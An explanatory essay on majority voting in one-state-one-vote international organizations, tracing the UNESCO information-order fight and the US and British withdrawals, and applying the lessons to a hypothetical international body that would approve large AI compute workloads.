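# Majority Rule Against Great Powers in One-State-One-Vote Organizations, from UNESCO to an AI Compute Body

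## How organizations of equal states take decisions, and what an AI compute body is

An international organization is a body that states set up by treaty and join as members. It typically has a secretariat for daily work and an assembly where members take decisions. In most of these assemblies, each member state has one vote, whatever its population, wealth or power. Under this rule, called one-state-one-vote, Nauru's vote counts as much as that of the United States. Because small and middling states far outnumber great powers, a coalition of weaker states can often pass a decision over a great power's objection.

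Since the 1970s, states have fought over majority rule at UNESCO, in the negotiations on deep-sea mining, and in the organization that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. States that won such votes have tended to describe them as protection against a dominant power, while states that lost have tended to say the organization was captured. The same dispute now arises in AI governance, where one idea is to let very large AI workloads run only with the approval of an international body whose members vote.

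### The voting rules

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has one of the simplest systems. The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) gives each member state one vote in the General Conference, the assembly of all members. A simple majority (more yes than no votes) settles most questions, but international conventions and amendments to the constitution need two-thirds. A member that falls too far behind on its contributions loses its vote, unless the Conference accepts that the arrears were beyond the member's control.

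The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a stricter rule for matters of substance. Its founding treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, requires members to seek consensus first. If they fail, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours and tries to broker an agreement. After that, two-thirds of the members "present and voting" can decide. *Sanctioning Syria* (2021), The Trench's analysis of OPCW voting, explains that this phrase covers only states that vote yes or no, so abstentions and absences are not counted.

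A proposal therefore passes whenever the yes votes are at least double the no votes, no matter how many states abstain or are absent. In June 2018 the OPCW's members adopted a decision by 82 votes to 24. The 82 were 77 percent of the votes cast but only 42 percent of the 193 members. Opponents would have needed 42 no votes to defeat those 82 yes votes. This number is the blocking minority, the smallest number of no votes that stops a decision under a given rule.

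Under consensus, a proposal is adopted without a vote if no member formally objects. NATO, the Western military alliance, decides only by consensus, so any ally can block a decision. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) describes how Turkey did this in March 2011. France wanted to keep political control of the bombing of Libya outside NATO. Turkey wanted NATO in charge, partly to restrain France, and blocked the alliance's planning until the matter could be settled.

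When members can vote if they fail to reach consensus, as at the OPCW, an observer can infer much less from the absence of objections. Such an organization can go years without a formal vote and still run on majority rule. Blake and Payton point out that opponents who know they would lose often see no point in forcing a vote. Sponsors who know they would lose may also give up. At the Inter-American Development Bank, which decides most things by consensus, sponsors have withdrawn loan proposals that lacked the votes.

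Three other devices give some members more say than others, or give groups of members a say of their own. The first is the veto. In the UN Security Council, nine of the fifteen members must vote yes, and any one of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can block a decision by voting no. The permanent five therefore cannot act without the votes of at least four other members. The powerful countries insisted on the veto and the small ones on the high threshold, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey by a research group that works on AI.

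Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic distress, bases votes mainly on a formula for the size of each member's economy, with about 5 percent of the total divided equally. Changes to its founding articles or to members' quotas need 85 percent of the votes. The United States is the only member with more than 15 percent, so it is the only member that can block these changes by itself.

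Chambered voting sorts members into groups by interest and lets a majority of any one group block a decision. The Council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, uses this system. Bräuninger argues that chambers are more likely to work than a single majority when conflicts among members are visible and lasting, provided each chamber holds a key group with its own interests.

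### What a higher threshold costs

The lawyers Eric Posner and Alan Sykes describe the choice among these rules as a trade-off between decision costs, which are the time and bargaining it takes to assemble enough votes, and exploitation costs, which fall on the states that lose. A higher threshold raises decision costs, because more states must agree, and lowers exploitation costs, because fewer can be outvoted. If all 193 members of a body vote, a simple majority can leave up to 96 on the losing side, a two-thirds majority up to 64, and unanimity none.

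Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, judge all the major voting systems unsatisfactory in some way. They attribute this more to the difficulty of designing voting rules than to the behaviour of great powers. They suggest quadratic voting, in which a member can buy extra votes on questions it cares about at a steeply rising price, but concede that states may find it too unusual to adopt soon.

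In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans use a small model to work out how much a majority can take from the states it outvotes. Suppose that membership is worth *θ* to the minority, and that leaving without a legal right to do so would bring it a loss of *w*. The majority can adopt a policy that transfers an amount *x* from the minority to itself. The minority will accept this as long as *θ − x* is at least *−w*. So the majority can take up to *θ + w*, which is everything the minority gains from membership plus the loss it would suffer by leaving. This limit falls to *θ* if the treaty lets members leave freely, and to zero if the minority has a veto.

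The model has only two blocs, each fully informed about the other, and Daßler and his co-authors expect real majorities to take less than the maximum. The model is useful for studying great powers because it defines a state as weak if it expects to be outvoted, so even a rich, well-armed state can be weak if its preferences are far from everyone else's. Daßler and his co-authors give the example of organizations where wealthy members pay most of the budget while poorer members decide how to spend it, which they say is common. They add that large donors have responded in the past by demanding a veto or leaving.

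Founders seem to have understood this. The same three scholars found a right of withdrawal in 41 percent of organizations that decide by unanimity, 57 percent of those with majority voting and 77 percent of those with weighted votes. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* quotes an adviser to the US State Department who, when the IMF was founded, described the right to leave as a brake on the states with the most votes. Any member can leave UNESCO by giving notice, and the departure takes effect at the end of the following calendar year.

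Founders can also make majority voting easier to accept by limiting what a majority can do. The UN General Assembly decides by majority and regularly outvotes powerful states. According to Forethought, those states expected this and made sure that the Assembly's resolutions would not be binding.

### How common each rule is

Blake and Payton collected the founding rules of 266 organizations that states created between 1944 and 2005. Daßler and his colleagues later removed some organizations and extended the list to 2014. Of the resulting 264, 122 (46 percent) began with majority voting, 94 (36 percent) with unanimity and 48 (18 percent) with weighted votes. Members have equal votes in more than four-fifths of these organizations, but a simple or larger majority of members can override a dissenting state in fewer than half of the 264. The figures are coarse because Blake and Payton recorded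 only the rule that each organization's highest body used for regular business, and they put simple majorities and two-thirds majorities in the same class.

They estimate that an organization with no special features and about five founding members has a roughly even chance of adopting unanimity. With 15 founders the chance falls to a quarter, and with more than 40, majority voting is more than 90 percent likely, presumably because a larger group is more likely to include a member who objects. A focus on international security raises the probability of unanimity by 48 percentage points. Banks and funds, which need large depositors, are 76 points more likely to weight their votes. Having a major power among the founders raises the probability of weighted voting by only 8 points.

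### The idea of an AI compute body

In AI governance, "compute" means the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house those chips. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) uses the term only for models capable enough to endanger public safety.

An AI compute body, which does not exist today, would be an international organization whose approval anyone would need to run very large AI workloads. The chips or data centres would not run a job above a set size until several parties had approved it, just as some safes open only when two people turn their keys. In one possible design, each chip would check for a digital signature that no government could produce alone. Member states would vote on whether to grant an authorization, which is a decision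 to allow a given use of frontier AI compute.

The nearest existing models have much less power. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities and can report a violation to the Security Council, but it cannot itself act against the violator. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify whether a country's regulation of civilian AI meets international standards. National regulators would still deal with the companies. Other states would put pressure on an uncertified country by refusing goods made with its AI, and perhaps by refusing to sell it chips. That country would lose trade but could go on using the machines it had, whereas a compute body could stop those machines from running a job.

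Maggi and Morelli's *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* models a world in which nobody can force a sovereign state to obey a vote. Unanimity is the best rule there in a wide range of cases, because a state that would have defied a decision has already vetoed it. A hardware lock would weaken that argument if it held, since an outvoted government could not simply carry on. But it would also give a government that expected to lose votes a strong reason to stay out of the body or to build chips without the lock.

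A failed vote would also have different consequences. When a proposal fails at UNESCO, member states mostly go on as before, but an applicant whose request for compute fails has to stop. A high threshold would therefore protect states that fear a particular workload, but it would also let a small minority block the state that wants to run it. In their trade-off, Posner and Sykes assume that the danger to a state lies in decisions that pass, whereas the danger to an applicant would be that its request is rejected.

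Past practice gives the designers of an AI compute body little guidance because it supports several different voting rules. The body would deal with security, and security decisions have usually required unanimity. A worldwide membership would favour majority voting. The body could also hardly work without the few states that make the chips or own most of them, and founders have tended to offer extra votes to win over such indispensable members.

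### Capture and protection

Capture occurs when a state or coalition controls an organization and uses its powers for ends outside its mandate. The mandate is the set of tasks and powers that the founding treaty gives the organization. To guard against capture, Trager and colleagues asked for decision procedures that would keep their proposed organization from serving political ends beyond its mandate. Protection is the use of collective votes to stop one state from exercising a power alone or escaping a shared rule.

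Anyone who alleges capture must show that some state or coalition can reliably get its way, and that it has used the organization for something the treaty does not cover. A long run of lost votes is evidence only of the first. Powerful states can capture an organization, as can a majority of weak ones. Developing countries complain that the World Bank, which weights votes by members' capital shares, favours borrowers on friendly terms with its creditors. If true, that would be grounds for investigating whether powerful states have captured the Bank.

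A claim of protection requires a particular state that was acting alone or evading a rule that bound the others, and some evidence that the vote restrained it. If the state ignored the vote and faced no consequences, the claim is weak. Both descriptions can fit a single decision, since a majority might stop a state from evading a rule and, in the same vote, give the organization a power its founders never agreed to.

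Much then depends on how one reads the founding treaty, which is often broad. UNESCO's constitution directs it to advance understanding among peoples "through all means of mass communication" and to recommend agreements that promote "the free flow of ideas by word and image". Governments could cite the first phrase to support redistributing the world's news coverage and the second to support leaving the press alone.

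## The Non-Aligned majority and the new information order at UNESCO, 1970 to 1980

During the 1970s, governments at UNESCO argued over what its constitution meant by mass communication and the free flow of ideas. By then, decolonization had given poorer states most of the votes. Many of them wanted a New World Information and Communication Order (NWICO), a programme to rebalance news and communication between rich and poor countries. Western governments and newspapers feared that it would put the press under state control.

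### A majority of former colonies

Thirty governments had a vote at UNESCO's first General Conference in 1946, according to *History of UNESCO*. Two years later there were 44 members. *Internationalization and Decentring of UNESCO* lists the non-Western states that joined afterwards. Several newly independent African countries, including Benin, Cameroon and Chad, joined in 1960, and another 12 African states followed between 1962 and 1968. Between 1972 and 1980, 21 more states from Africa, Asia, the Caribbean and South America joined.

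In July 1979 George Dalley, a US State Department official, told a congressional subcommittee that UNESCO had gained almost a hundred members in 30 years, nearly all of them former colonies and almost all poor. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *UNESCO and Freedom of Information* (1979). UNESCO had 44 members in 1948, so the newcomers would have made up roughly two-thirds of the organization. If they voted together, they could pass any ordinary resolution and would come close to the two-thirds majority required for a convention.

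The largest group in the majority was the Non-Aligned Movement, made up mostly of postcolonial states that had joined neither side in the Cold War and often voted together. Its 1973 summit in Algiers represented 75 developing countries, a majority of the United Nations' members at the time. The Soviet Union and its allies often supported the movement. Kaarle Nordenstreng (2010), in *MacBride Report as a Culmination of NWICO*, describes this relationship as an alliance without any official agreement. Nordenstreng, a Finnish media scholar, defended the new order and helped negotiate one of its main texts, so he is not a neutral source.

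The United States suffered an early defeat in 1972, in a dispute over satellites that would broadcast television directly into people's homes. Most governments wanted broadcasters to obtain a country's consent before transmitting programmes into it. The United States considered this censorship at the source and lost a test vote by 100 to 1. That result is weak evidence of a Non-Aligned bloc, because America's allies also declined to vote with it.

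### The complaint about one-way news

The United States had championed the free flow of information since the Second World War. The historian Michael Homberg, in *Die Mass Media Declaration (1978)*, traces this partly to commercial interests. American and European companies had divided the world's news markets into spheres of influence, and American news producers expected to benefit if those markets opened to competition.

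By the 1970s many developing countries had concluded that a free flow of information among such unequal partners would run in one direction. Four Western agencies (Associated Press, United Press International, Reuters and Agence France-Presse) supplied most international news. Homberg reports mid-decade estimates of their share ranging from 75 to 97 percent. The wide range suggests that nobody had measured the share very well, but even the lowest estimate left at most a quarter of the news to other suppliers. By another estimate, at least 80 percent of news, films and broadcasts combined travelled from rich countries to poor ones.

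The receiving countries also had very few radios and newspapers of their own. The media history chapter *Global Media development 1940s–1970s* (Revolutions in Communication, 2025) cites a 1962 study that found two radios and one newspaper subscription for every 100 people in Africa. The United States had about 70 radios and 33 subscriptions per 100 people. In 1962, the UN General Assembly also expressed concern that 70 percent of the world's population lacked adequate information facilities.

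Prices made this worse. Elie Abel, an American professor of journalism, told the House subcommittee that poor countries usually paid more for satellite and other telecommunications links because they tended to send short transmissions, which meant operators had to keep turning the power on and off. Jerry Friedheim, who represented American newspaper publishers and strongly opposed much of the new order, said that in many parts of Africa a telephone call to a neighbouring country cost more than a call to Paris or London. Neither man had reason to exaggerate the Non-Aligned case. There was also a fear that rich states would take the best radio frequencies and satellite orbits before poorer states could use them.

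Mustapha Masmoudi, Tunisia's delegate to UNESCO, gathered these grievances into a single paper in 1978 at the request of the Non-Aligned countries' information council. He objected to the content of the news as well as its ownership. In his view, Western agencies reported mainly sensational and negative news about poor countries, which had to rely on the same agencies to learn about each other. Latin American governments had made the related argument at a UNESCO conference in San José in 1976 that information would flow freely only when all countries had equal access to its sources and an equal part in controlling its channels.

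The Non-Aligned countries tried to build an alternative. In July 1976 their information ministers met in New Delhi and created a pool through which national news agencies could exchange stories. By 1982 it linked more than 80 agencies and carried about 40,000 words a day, while Reuters and Associated Press circulated over a million. Homberg adds that participating governments used the pool to improve their image and secure their authority at home.

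### The Soviet draft and the Nairobi conference

Non-Aligned leaders meeting at Algiers in 1973 declared that imperialism extended to culture and society, and called for "concerted action in the fields of mass communication". They wanted to reorganize the communication channels left by colonial rule. At its next summit, in Colombo in August 1976, the movement likened the importance of a new information order to that of the new international economic order that developing countries were demanding at the UN.

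The text that most alarmed the West began with a 1972 UNESCO resolution, sponsored by the Soviet Union, that asked for a declaration on the "use" of the mass media to strengthen peace and oppose war propaganda, racism and apartheid. Sweden prepared a draft for the 1974 General Conference, but members could not agree on it. In December 1975 government delegates met in Paris to try again. A Soviet proposal there would have made states "responsible for the activities in the international sphere of all mass media" under their jurisdiction.

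If that clause made a government answer to other governments for what its newspapers published abroad, the government would have needed some way of controlling those newspapers. Moscow, for example, might have been able to lodge a formal complaint with Washington about an article in the *Washington Post*.

At the Paris meeting, the majority stopped looking for consensus and decided to refer in the draft's preamble to a recent UN resolution that called Zionism a form of racism. The American delegation walked out, and the majority finished the draft without it.

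That draft went to the General Conference in Nairobi in late 1976, with the clause on state responsibility as its twelfth article. Members referred the draft to a committee without voting on it, and the committee asked UNESCO's Director-General, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow of Senegal, to prepare a new version after wide consultation.

There are two explanations for this retreat. Friedheim told the House subcommittee that developing countries disagreed with the Soviet view on government control of the press. If so, there may never have been a majority for the clause. Nordenstreng puts more weight on Western pressure. The United States threatened to leave UNESCO, and Western diplomats offered developing countries help with their media if they would play down the declaration. If this explanation is right, the majority may have had the votes but preferred not to use them.

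Both explanations are plausible, partly because the Non-Aligned and Soviet governments wanted different things. Soviet diplomats mainly wanted to establish the principle that states should govern what the media do across borders, which would have helped them keep out Western reporting and broadcasts. The Non-Aligned governments' proposals were mostly for equipment, training, lower charges and news agencies of their own, along with some recognition that the existing system was unfair. At Nairobi, Tunisia secured American support for a resolution favouring communications aid. The more orthodox East European governments were suspicious of Non-Aligned ideas such as interdependence, which they thought might erode Marxist-Leninist doctrine.

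The separation was never complete, because many Non-Aligned governments controlled the press at home and some of their demands went beyond funding and equipment. Dalley thought that some of these states wanted development as strongly as others wanted repression.

### What members took out of the Mass Media Declaration

M'Bow issued a new draft in September 1978, but it was still unacceptable to Western governments. According to Dalley, it tended to foster government control and placed many duties on the media. Negotiations at that autumn's General Conference in Paris took about three weeks. Nordenstreng worked on the text in a small private group with a senior British journalist and a Peruvian who was both a journalist and a diplomat. Nordenstreng represented the socialist countries, although he says he had no mandate from Moscow.

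On 17 November, ten Western states, including the United States, France and West Germany, submitted their own version. They wanted to delete the passages that presented the press as an advocate of human rights and a critic of racism, apartheid and warmongering. The socialist and Non-Aligned versions gave those passages more emphasis.

The conference adopted the declaration by acclamation, without a vote, as M'Bow reported in the United Nations' *International relations in the sphere of information and mass communications* (1979). The final text no longer contained the clause on state responsibility or any other mention of government control. The title had changed from principles "governing the use" of the mass media to principles "concerning the contribution" of the mass media. The text also included new language on the diversity of sources and the freedom of journalists to report.

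The Western states did not get everything they wanted. The passages on racism, apartheid and war stayed in, and the declaration credited the media with giving a voice to peoples who struggle against colonialism and foreign occupation. A demand for a right of reply survived only as a statement that the views of those who feel that published information has harmed their efforts for peace or human rights should also reach the public. The statement did not oblige any newspaper to print those views.

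Homberg concludes that most of the Non-Aligned proposals prevailed, while American officials told Congress that they had won. These judgments are compatible because the Non-Aligned countries kept the political themes that mattered to them, while Western countries removed the powers that concerned them. The final text, UNESCO's *Declaration on Fundamental Principles concerning the Contribution of the Mass Media* (1978), also contains a version of the "new order" slogan, although Homberg writes that the slogan was left out. The preamble mentions the aspirations of developing countries for "a new, more just and more effective world information and communication order", but does not commit members to creating one.

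A declaration of this kind does not bind states the way a convention does. Abel told the House subcommittee that the negotiators had made the draft toothless. He also warned that the more extreme supporters of the new order did not consider the matter closed. When UNESCO's commission on communication met two months later, these supporters tried to restore what the conference had removed.

The same conference passed a separate resolution endorsing efforts to establish a new order. The United States and seven allies abstained. M'Bow's report to the UN nevertheless called the resolutions on the subject unanimous, which was true only in the sense that nobody had voted against them.

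A few weeks later, before the end of 1978, the UN General Assembly took up the idea by consensus. The developing countries had put the new order on the agenda, but this time the United States wrote a good part of its official description. John Reinhardt, who had led the US delegation in Paris, told the House subcommittee that his negotiators chose the words "more just and more effective" to suggest gradual improvement of the existing system. They also tied the order to the "free circulation" of information.

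### The MacBride commission

M'Bow had created the commission after the Nairobi conference to study "the totality of communication problems in the modern world". Its 16 members, who included Abel and Masmoudi, came from Western, socialist and developing countries. The chairman was Seán MacBride, an Irish statesman who had won both the Nobel and the Lenin peace prizes. Nordenstreng regards the commission as a clever way of avoiding a political crisis, since eminent people could spend a few years on questions that had almost split the conference.

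The commission's report, UNESCO's *Many voices, one world* (1980), found that the unequal flow of communication was making developing countries more dependent on the industrial West. It recommended more training and protection for journalists, support for national media and less commercialization. It also supported freedom of the press and rejected censorship.

Sarah Goddard Power, a State Department official, called the result a "mixed bag" when she testified before Congress that September. She liked the stand against censorship but disliked what she saw as a bias against commercial advertising. Her testimony is in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of U.S. Preparation for the 1980 UNESCO General Conference* (1981).

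Some of the new order's supporters were disappointed too. Nordenstreng complained that the commission had left the order vague. The Dutch scholar Cees Hamelink thought the commission had underestimated transnational corporations, which he considered likely to run any new information order. Two members of the commission, the novelist Gabriel García Márquez and the Chilean Juan Somavía, added a dissent. They agreed that poor countries needed better equipment but argued that money and training alone would spread Western values and corporate interests.

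Governments never voted on the commission's recommendations one by one. M'Bow treated the report as advice to himself and asked member states for their views on his comments. This made the report easier for everyone to welcome but left it less clear what they had accepted.

### The votes at Belgrade

The General Conference made the decisions in Belgrade in September and October 1980. *Background and References*, a British government briefing, lists four resolutions on communication. The figures below for the Venezuelan proposal come from Nordenstreng and record the vote in the conference's programme commission.

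| Resolution | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuelan proposal | Begin studies on the principles of a new order and consider a declaration on it | 51 for, 6 against, 26 abstentions |
| 4/20, a Soviet proposal | Follow up the Mass Media Declaration | 68 for, 1 against, 27 abstentions |
| 4/21 | Create a programme for communication development | Consensus |
| 4/19 | Respond to the MacBride report and list possible foundations of a new order | Consensus |

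The majority could clearly win a vote when it wanted to. Had every abstaining state voted no, the Venezuelan proposal would still have passed by 51 to 32, and the Soviet proposal by 68 to 28. If a two-thirds majority had also been required, the Soviet proposal would still have passed with 71 percent of the votes, but the Venezuelan one would have failed with 61 percent.

Nordenstreng lists the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and New Zealand as the countries that opposed Venezuela, while the British briefing leaves out the United States. In either case the opposition was small, and the resolution only asked for studies. The opponents worried about where the studies would lead, since the Mass Media Declaration had also begun with a request for a draft.

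UNESCO adopted the resolution on the MacBride report by consensus, so a count of formal votes would miss Britain's defeat. Britain accepted the resolution with extreme reluctance, and only because it could find no other state willing to oppose it or abstain. British officials thought the text stressed the rights and responsibilities of governments at the expense of individuals. They also objected to drafting principles in a few hurried sessions after the commission had spent two years on the subject without proposing a global strategy.

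But the resolution itself was a compromise. The UN General Assembly later recorded, in a resolution on information, that it had been adopted by consensus on 27 October 1980. The UNESCO resolution lists 11 considerations on which the new order "could be based". They include ending imbalances, removing the harmful effects of "certain monopolies, public or private", and helping developing countries build their own media. They also include a plurality of sources, freedom of the press and freedom of journalists, which the text describes as inseparable from responsibility. Because the clause on monopolies covered public ones, critics could use it against state broadcasters as well as Western agencies.

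Nordenstreng concedes that bargaining over this list favoured the Western position. He gives more weight to the next paragraph, in which members agreed that the order "should be based" on the principles of international law in the UN Charter. In his view, this placed the media within a legal framework. But the commitment was very general, and every UN member had already accepted the Charter.

Western states also agreed in this resolution to something quite close to the Venezuelan proposal. They asked M'Bow to sponsor studies for "specific and practical proposals" on establishing the new order and to call a meeting of experts. The main difference was that the resolution did not mention a future declaration of principles.

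### The communication development programme

The International Programme for the Development of Communication grew out of a bargain over money. Non-Aligned countries had wanted an international fund for their media. At the 1978 conference the United States instead offered training and satellite services, which people soon compared to the Marshall Plan. It also proposed a consultative group to match needs with donors. Reinhardt described the group as a counter to the fund, which would have centralized too much authority in UNESCO and required money that the United States could not give.

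An intergovernmental conference in Paris worked out the basic design in April 1980, and the Belgrade conference adopted it. The United Nations' *Co-operation and assistance in the application and improvement of national information* (1980) reproduces the details. The General Conference would elect a council of 35 states, with seats distributed by region and rotating membership. The council would try to reach consensus, but if that failed, it would vote, with one vote per member. It would set priorities, look for money and allocate contributions to projects.

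Neither side got quite what it had asked for. The United States had preferred to involve several agencies, but the programme ended up inside UNESCO. The developing countries did not get their fund, although members told M'Bow to keep exploring the idea. UNESCO set aside $1.75 million from its regular budget over three years for the launch, and everything else depended on contributions.

Developing countries could expect to hold most of the council's seats, but they could not use their votes to make rich countries contribute, which significantly limited majority rule. Revolutions in Communication reports that the United States later backed away from its promised support and preferred to give aid directly to individual countries.

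Officials from several governments claimed success after Belgrade. Power said the United States had continued to turn UNESCO away from Soviet-inspired approaches and won a practical institution for development. Yuri Kashlev, who ran the Soviet commission for UNESCO, called the conference a major victory for the socialist and developing countries. Ivo Margan, the head of Yugoslavia's delegation, said it had completed ten years of Non-Aligned work. The texts best support a more modest reading, that the majority had made its subject unavoidable and secured a new programme but had repeatedly given up the language its opponents feared most.

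### The argument over press freedom

The compromises did not reassure Western newspapers. Friedheim argued that much of what people called the new order was still a version of the Soviet draft. He listed proposals for an international code of ethics that governments would enforce and a right of correction that would let them influence what newspapers printed. Some governments also wanted to "protect" journalists from pressure by their employers. He pointed out that a state might first decide who counted as a journalist, and Panama had recently begun to license them. He feared a world of "information islands", in which people in one country would learn almost nothing about events in another.

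Licensing of journalists also came up in the MacBride commission, where Abel first raised it as an abuse to condemn. He was dismayed when MacBride proposed something that seemed to him very close to it. An African colleague on the commission told Abel that journalists in his own country liked being registered because a place on the official list gave them status. The commission eventually opposed licensing.

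Dalley's list of Non-Aligned demands went further than Friedheim's, including a right to censor news crossing national borders and a supranational tribunal to monitor the media. Neither appears in the Mass Media Declaration or the Belgrade resolution on the MacBride report, but critics' objections went beyond what members had already adopted. The *Washington Post* complained in 1978 that even an acceptable declaration "condoned the idea" that governments could "call the media tune". It doubted the motives of communist states that routinely controlled their media, and of developing countries that did so when it suited them. *The IPDC*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, treated even "balance" and "imbalance" as code words for the new order.

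Supporters of the order answered that Western editors had confused a plea for more equipment with a demand to control content. Altaf Gauhar, who edited a magazine sympathetic to the Non-Aligned countries, wrote that people in the Third World were struggling to establish a free press, not to abolish one. Leonard Sussman, an American delegate to UNESCO, rejected any control of content but also thought that Western journalists had generally failed to distinguish the two. He argued that this hurt their own case because it seemed to confirm that they reported poorly on developing countries.

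They also argued that rules for the media were not new. Nordenstreng counted 44 international instruments with some bearing on the mass media by the late 1970s, and saw the new order largely as a collection of existing principles. Western countries had rules of their own. American antitrust law had forced the broadcaster NBC to break up in 1943 and Associated Press to open its membership in 1945.

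These examples are a good answer to the claim that all regulation of media companies is censorship. They are a weaker answer to the objection about licensing, because antitrust law limits what a company may own, whereas licensing can determine who is allowed to report. Abel accepted much of the Non-Aligned complaint and supported cheaper satellite links and more training for poor countries. But he said he would dissent publicly rather than sign a report that placed new restrictions on the flow of information.

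## The American and British withdrawals from UNESCO and what followed

On 28 December 1983, three years after the Belgrade conference, the United States gave notice that it would leave UNESCO. Jean Gerard, the American ambassador, took a three-page letter from Secretary of State George Shultz to M'Bow's office in Paris. *Waving Goodbye to UNESCO* (Tifft, 1984) reports that M'Bow barely glanced at it and said, with a stiff smile, that he would read it with great interest.

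A State Department spokesman said that UNESCO had "extraneously politicized virtually every subject it deals with". He also complained of its hostility to the free market and the free press, and of "unrestrained budgetary expansion". M'Bow replied, according to *United States informs UNESCO of intent to withdraw*, that Washington should distinguish the opinions of individual member states from UNESCO's own activities. The withdrawal would not take effect until the end of 1984, and Shultz offered to reconsider if the organization improved significantly.

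### The decision in Washington

Gregory Newell, the assistant secretary of state responsible for international organizations, had spent six months reviewing American membership. His confidential recommendation is among the papers that Hill circulated to a government committee the following year, in *IPC Meeting on UNESCO, November 9, 1984, 2:00 P.M* (Hill, 1984). Newell argued that the United States got little from UNESCO that it could not get elsewhere and could not change the organization much by staying. He also expected that leaving would strengthen American influence in other UN agencies.

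Newell put the cost of membership at $50 million a year. In the model by Daßler and his co-authors, *θ* is the value of membership to an outvoted state, and Newell had in effect estimated it to be close to zero. A state that values membership so little and can leave freely has almost no reason to accept decisions it dislikes.

Many of the people Newell consulted disagreed with him. The US National Commission for UNESCO, which Congress had created to link UNESCO with American educational, scientific and cultural groups, voted overwhelmingly to stay. It reported that the 13 federal agencies and 83 embassies and consulates that answered Newell's review had not recommended leaving. According to a State Department memo in the Reagan Library's *United States National Commission for UNESCO*, only eight commissioners were present to support the administration. Newell's backers were mostly senior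 officials, including Jeane Kirkpatrick, the ambassador to the UN, and Gerard.

The Heritage Foundation had also campaigned for withdrawal. James Scheuer, a liberal Democratic congressman, described the decision as throwing "a pound of raw meat to the radical right". But after looking into UNESCO for a year, he told Kroeger that the decision was correct (*UNESCO Pullout*, 1984).

Kroeger found general agreement that the American notice of withdrawal had caused a "sea change" at UNESCO, and that people there were considering reform seriously for the first time. M'Bow filled the post of deputy, which had been vacant for nearly three years, and let other officials make some appointments. The executive board accepted a budget with no growth, but added $8 million that Washington found objectionable. On 19 December 1984 Newell announced that too little had changed, and the United States left at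 the end of the month.

The timetable made a better result unlikely. Maarten Mourik, the Dutch ambassador who coordinated the Western reform group, pointed out that structural changes needed a session of the General Conference, which would not meet until autumn 1985. Leonard Sussman, a vice-chairman of the National Commission, complained that the US government had not given even its closest allies a specific list of grievances. Newell did send M'Bow detailed suggestions, but not until July.

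### Britain follows

On 22 November 1984 the foreign secretary announced that Britain would give notice of withdrawal, effective at the end of 1985, which allowed time for the General Conference to meet first. The overseas development minister, Timothy Raison, promised to reconsider late in 1985 in light of progress on reform, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record. The General Conference met in Sofia in autumn 1985.

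The progress did not satisfy Raison. In *1985 Statement on UK Withdrawal from UNESCO*, Raison (1985) complained of "inefficiency, over-politicisation and obscure programming". Hansard (1985) records that on 5 December he made the government's case for withdrawal, saying that UNESCO's work had attacked "those very values which it was designed to uphold" and again criticizing its management.

Mourik had considered Britain's demands weaker than America's because they did not include changes to UNESCO's structure. Britain's departure therefore suggests either that UNESCO had hardly reformed or that Britain cared more about solidarity with Washington than about its demands. Later American audits support the first explanation but cannot rule out the second.

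### How much the new information order mattered

Many writers on communication have treated the new information order as the real cause of the withdrawals. *Electronic Colonialism* (McPhail, 1987) attributes both to it. Henri Pigeat, who ran Agence France-Presse at the time, also thought that the argument over news, rather than money, had driven the two countries out (Díez, *Unesco in the International Press (1974-1984)*).

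The confidential papers support a weaker claim. Newell called the order a real threat to press freedom and reminded Shultz that American law required an end to funding if UNESCO took certain actions against the press. But he did not say UNESCO had taken any. He worried that the order's supporters would keep trying, and that the most the United States could ever win was "an occasional tactical retreat". He expected the same of a proposed code of conduct for multinational companies, which might have covered film, publishing and television.

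This is an objection to majority rule as much as to the order. A majority that drops a proposal at one conference can bring it back at the next, so no compromise over the text could have fully satisfied Newell. Sussman had criticized the order for years but still wanted to stay in UNESCO and fight it from inside.

The dispute over Israel was older. In 1974 members excluded Israel from a regional group, partly because of its archaeological excavations in Jerusalem. Congress suspended American payments, members softened the sanctions, and Israel rejoined the group in 1976. American funding resumed the next year. Newell wrote in 1983 that anti-Israel attitudes remained deeply rooted at UNESCO. Yet the Israeli government feared that Israel might be expelled once the United States had left, and Newell proposed to reassure it. A wish to protect Israel therefore does little to explain why the United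 States left when it did.

### Money and management

American officials overstated a real complaint about the budget. UNESCO's two-year budget had risen from $165.1 million to $374.4 million in a decade, according to Tifft, but much of that increase was inflation. In *UNESCO* (1992), the General Accounting Office, which audits programmes for Congress, recalculated the growth using constant prices and a constant exchange rate.

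| Budget period | Real growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1977–78 | 7.5% |
| 1979–80 | −1.0% |
| 1981–83 | 1.0% |
| 1984–85 | 7.9% |
| 1986–87 | −14.3% |
| 1988–89 | −2.2% |
| 1990–91 | 2.3% |
| 1992–93 | 1.8% |

UNESCO's budget had hardly grown in real terms for five years, but the one that members adopted in November 1983 grew quickly. At the time, Newell was asking every UN agency for no growth. Members may not have known how large the increase was. In 1984 GAO found that UNESCO had departed from its usual methods of calculation and had not clearly explained the change from the previous budget.

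Kirkpatrick criticized one-state-one-vote on budgetary grounds, saying that "those who pay the bill don't have the votes". A year earlier, the Heritage Foundation's *UNESCO, Where Culture Becomes Propaganda* (1982) had blamed the same rule for letting poorer and Soviet-aligned states set UNESCO's cultural policy. According to GAO figures for 1990–91, eighty-four countries, just over half the membership, together paid 1.2 percent of the dues, while the ten largest contributors paid 71 percent.

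But the United States was the only country that voted against the 1984–85 budget, even though other large contributors would also have to pay for the increase. A large budget is not by itself evidence of capture, since setting the budget is one of the General Conference's ordinary tasks. Kirkpatrick would have needed to show that the majority was spending the money on things outside UNESCO's mandate.

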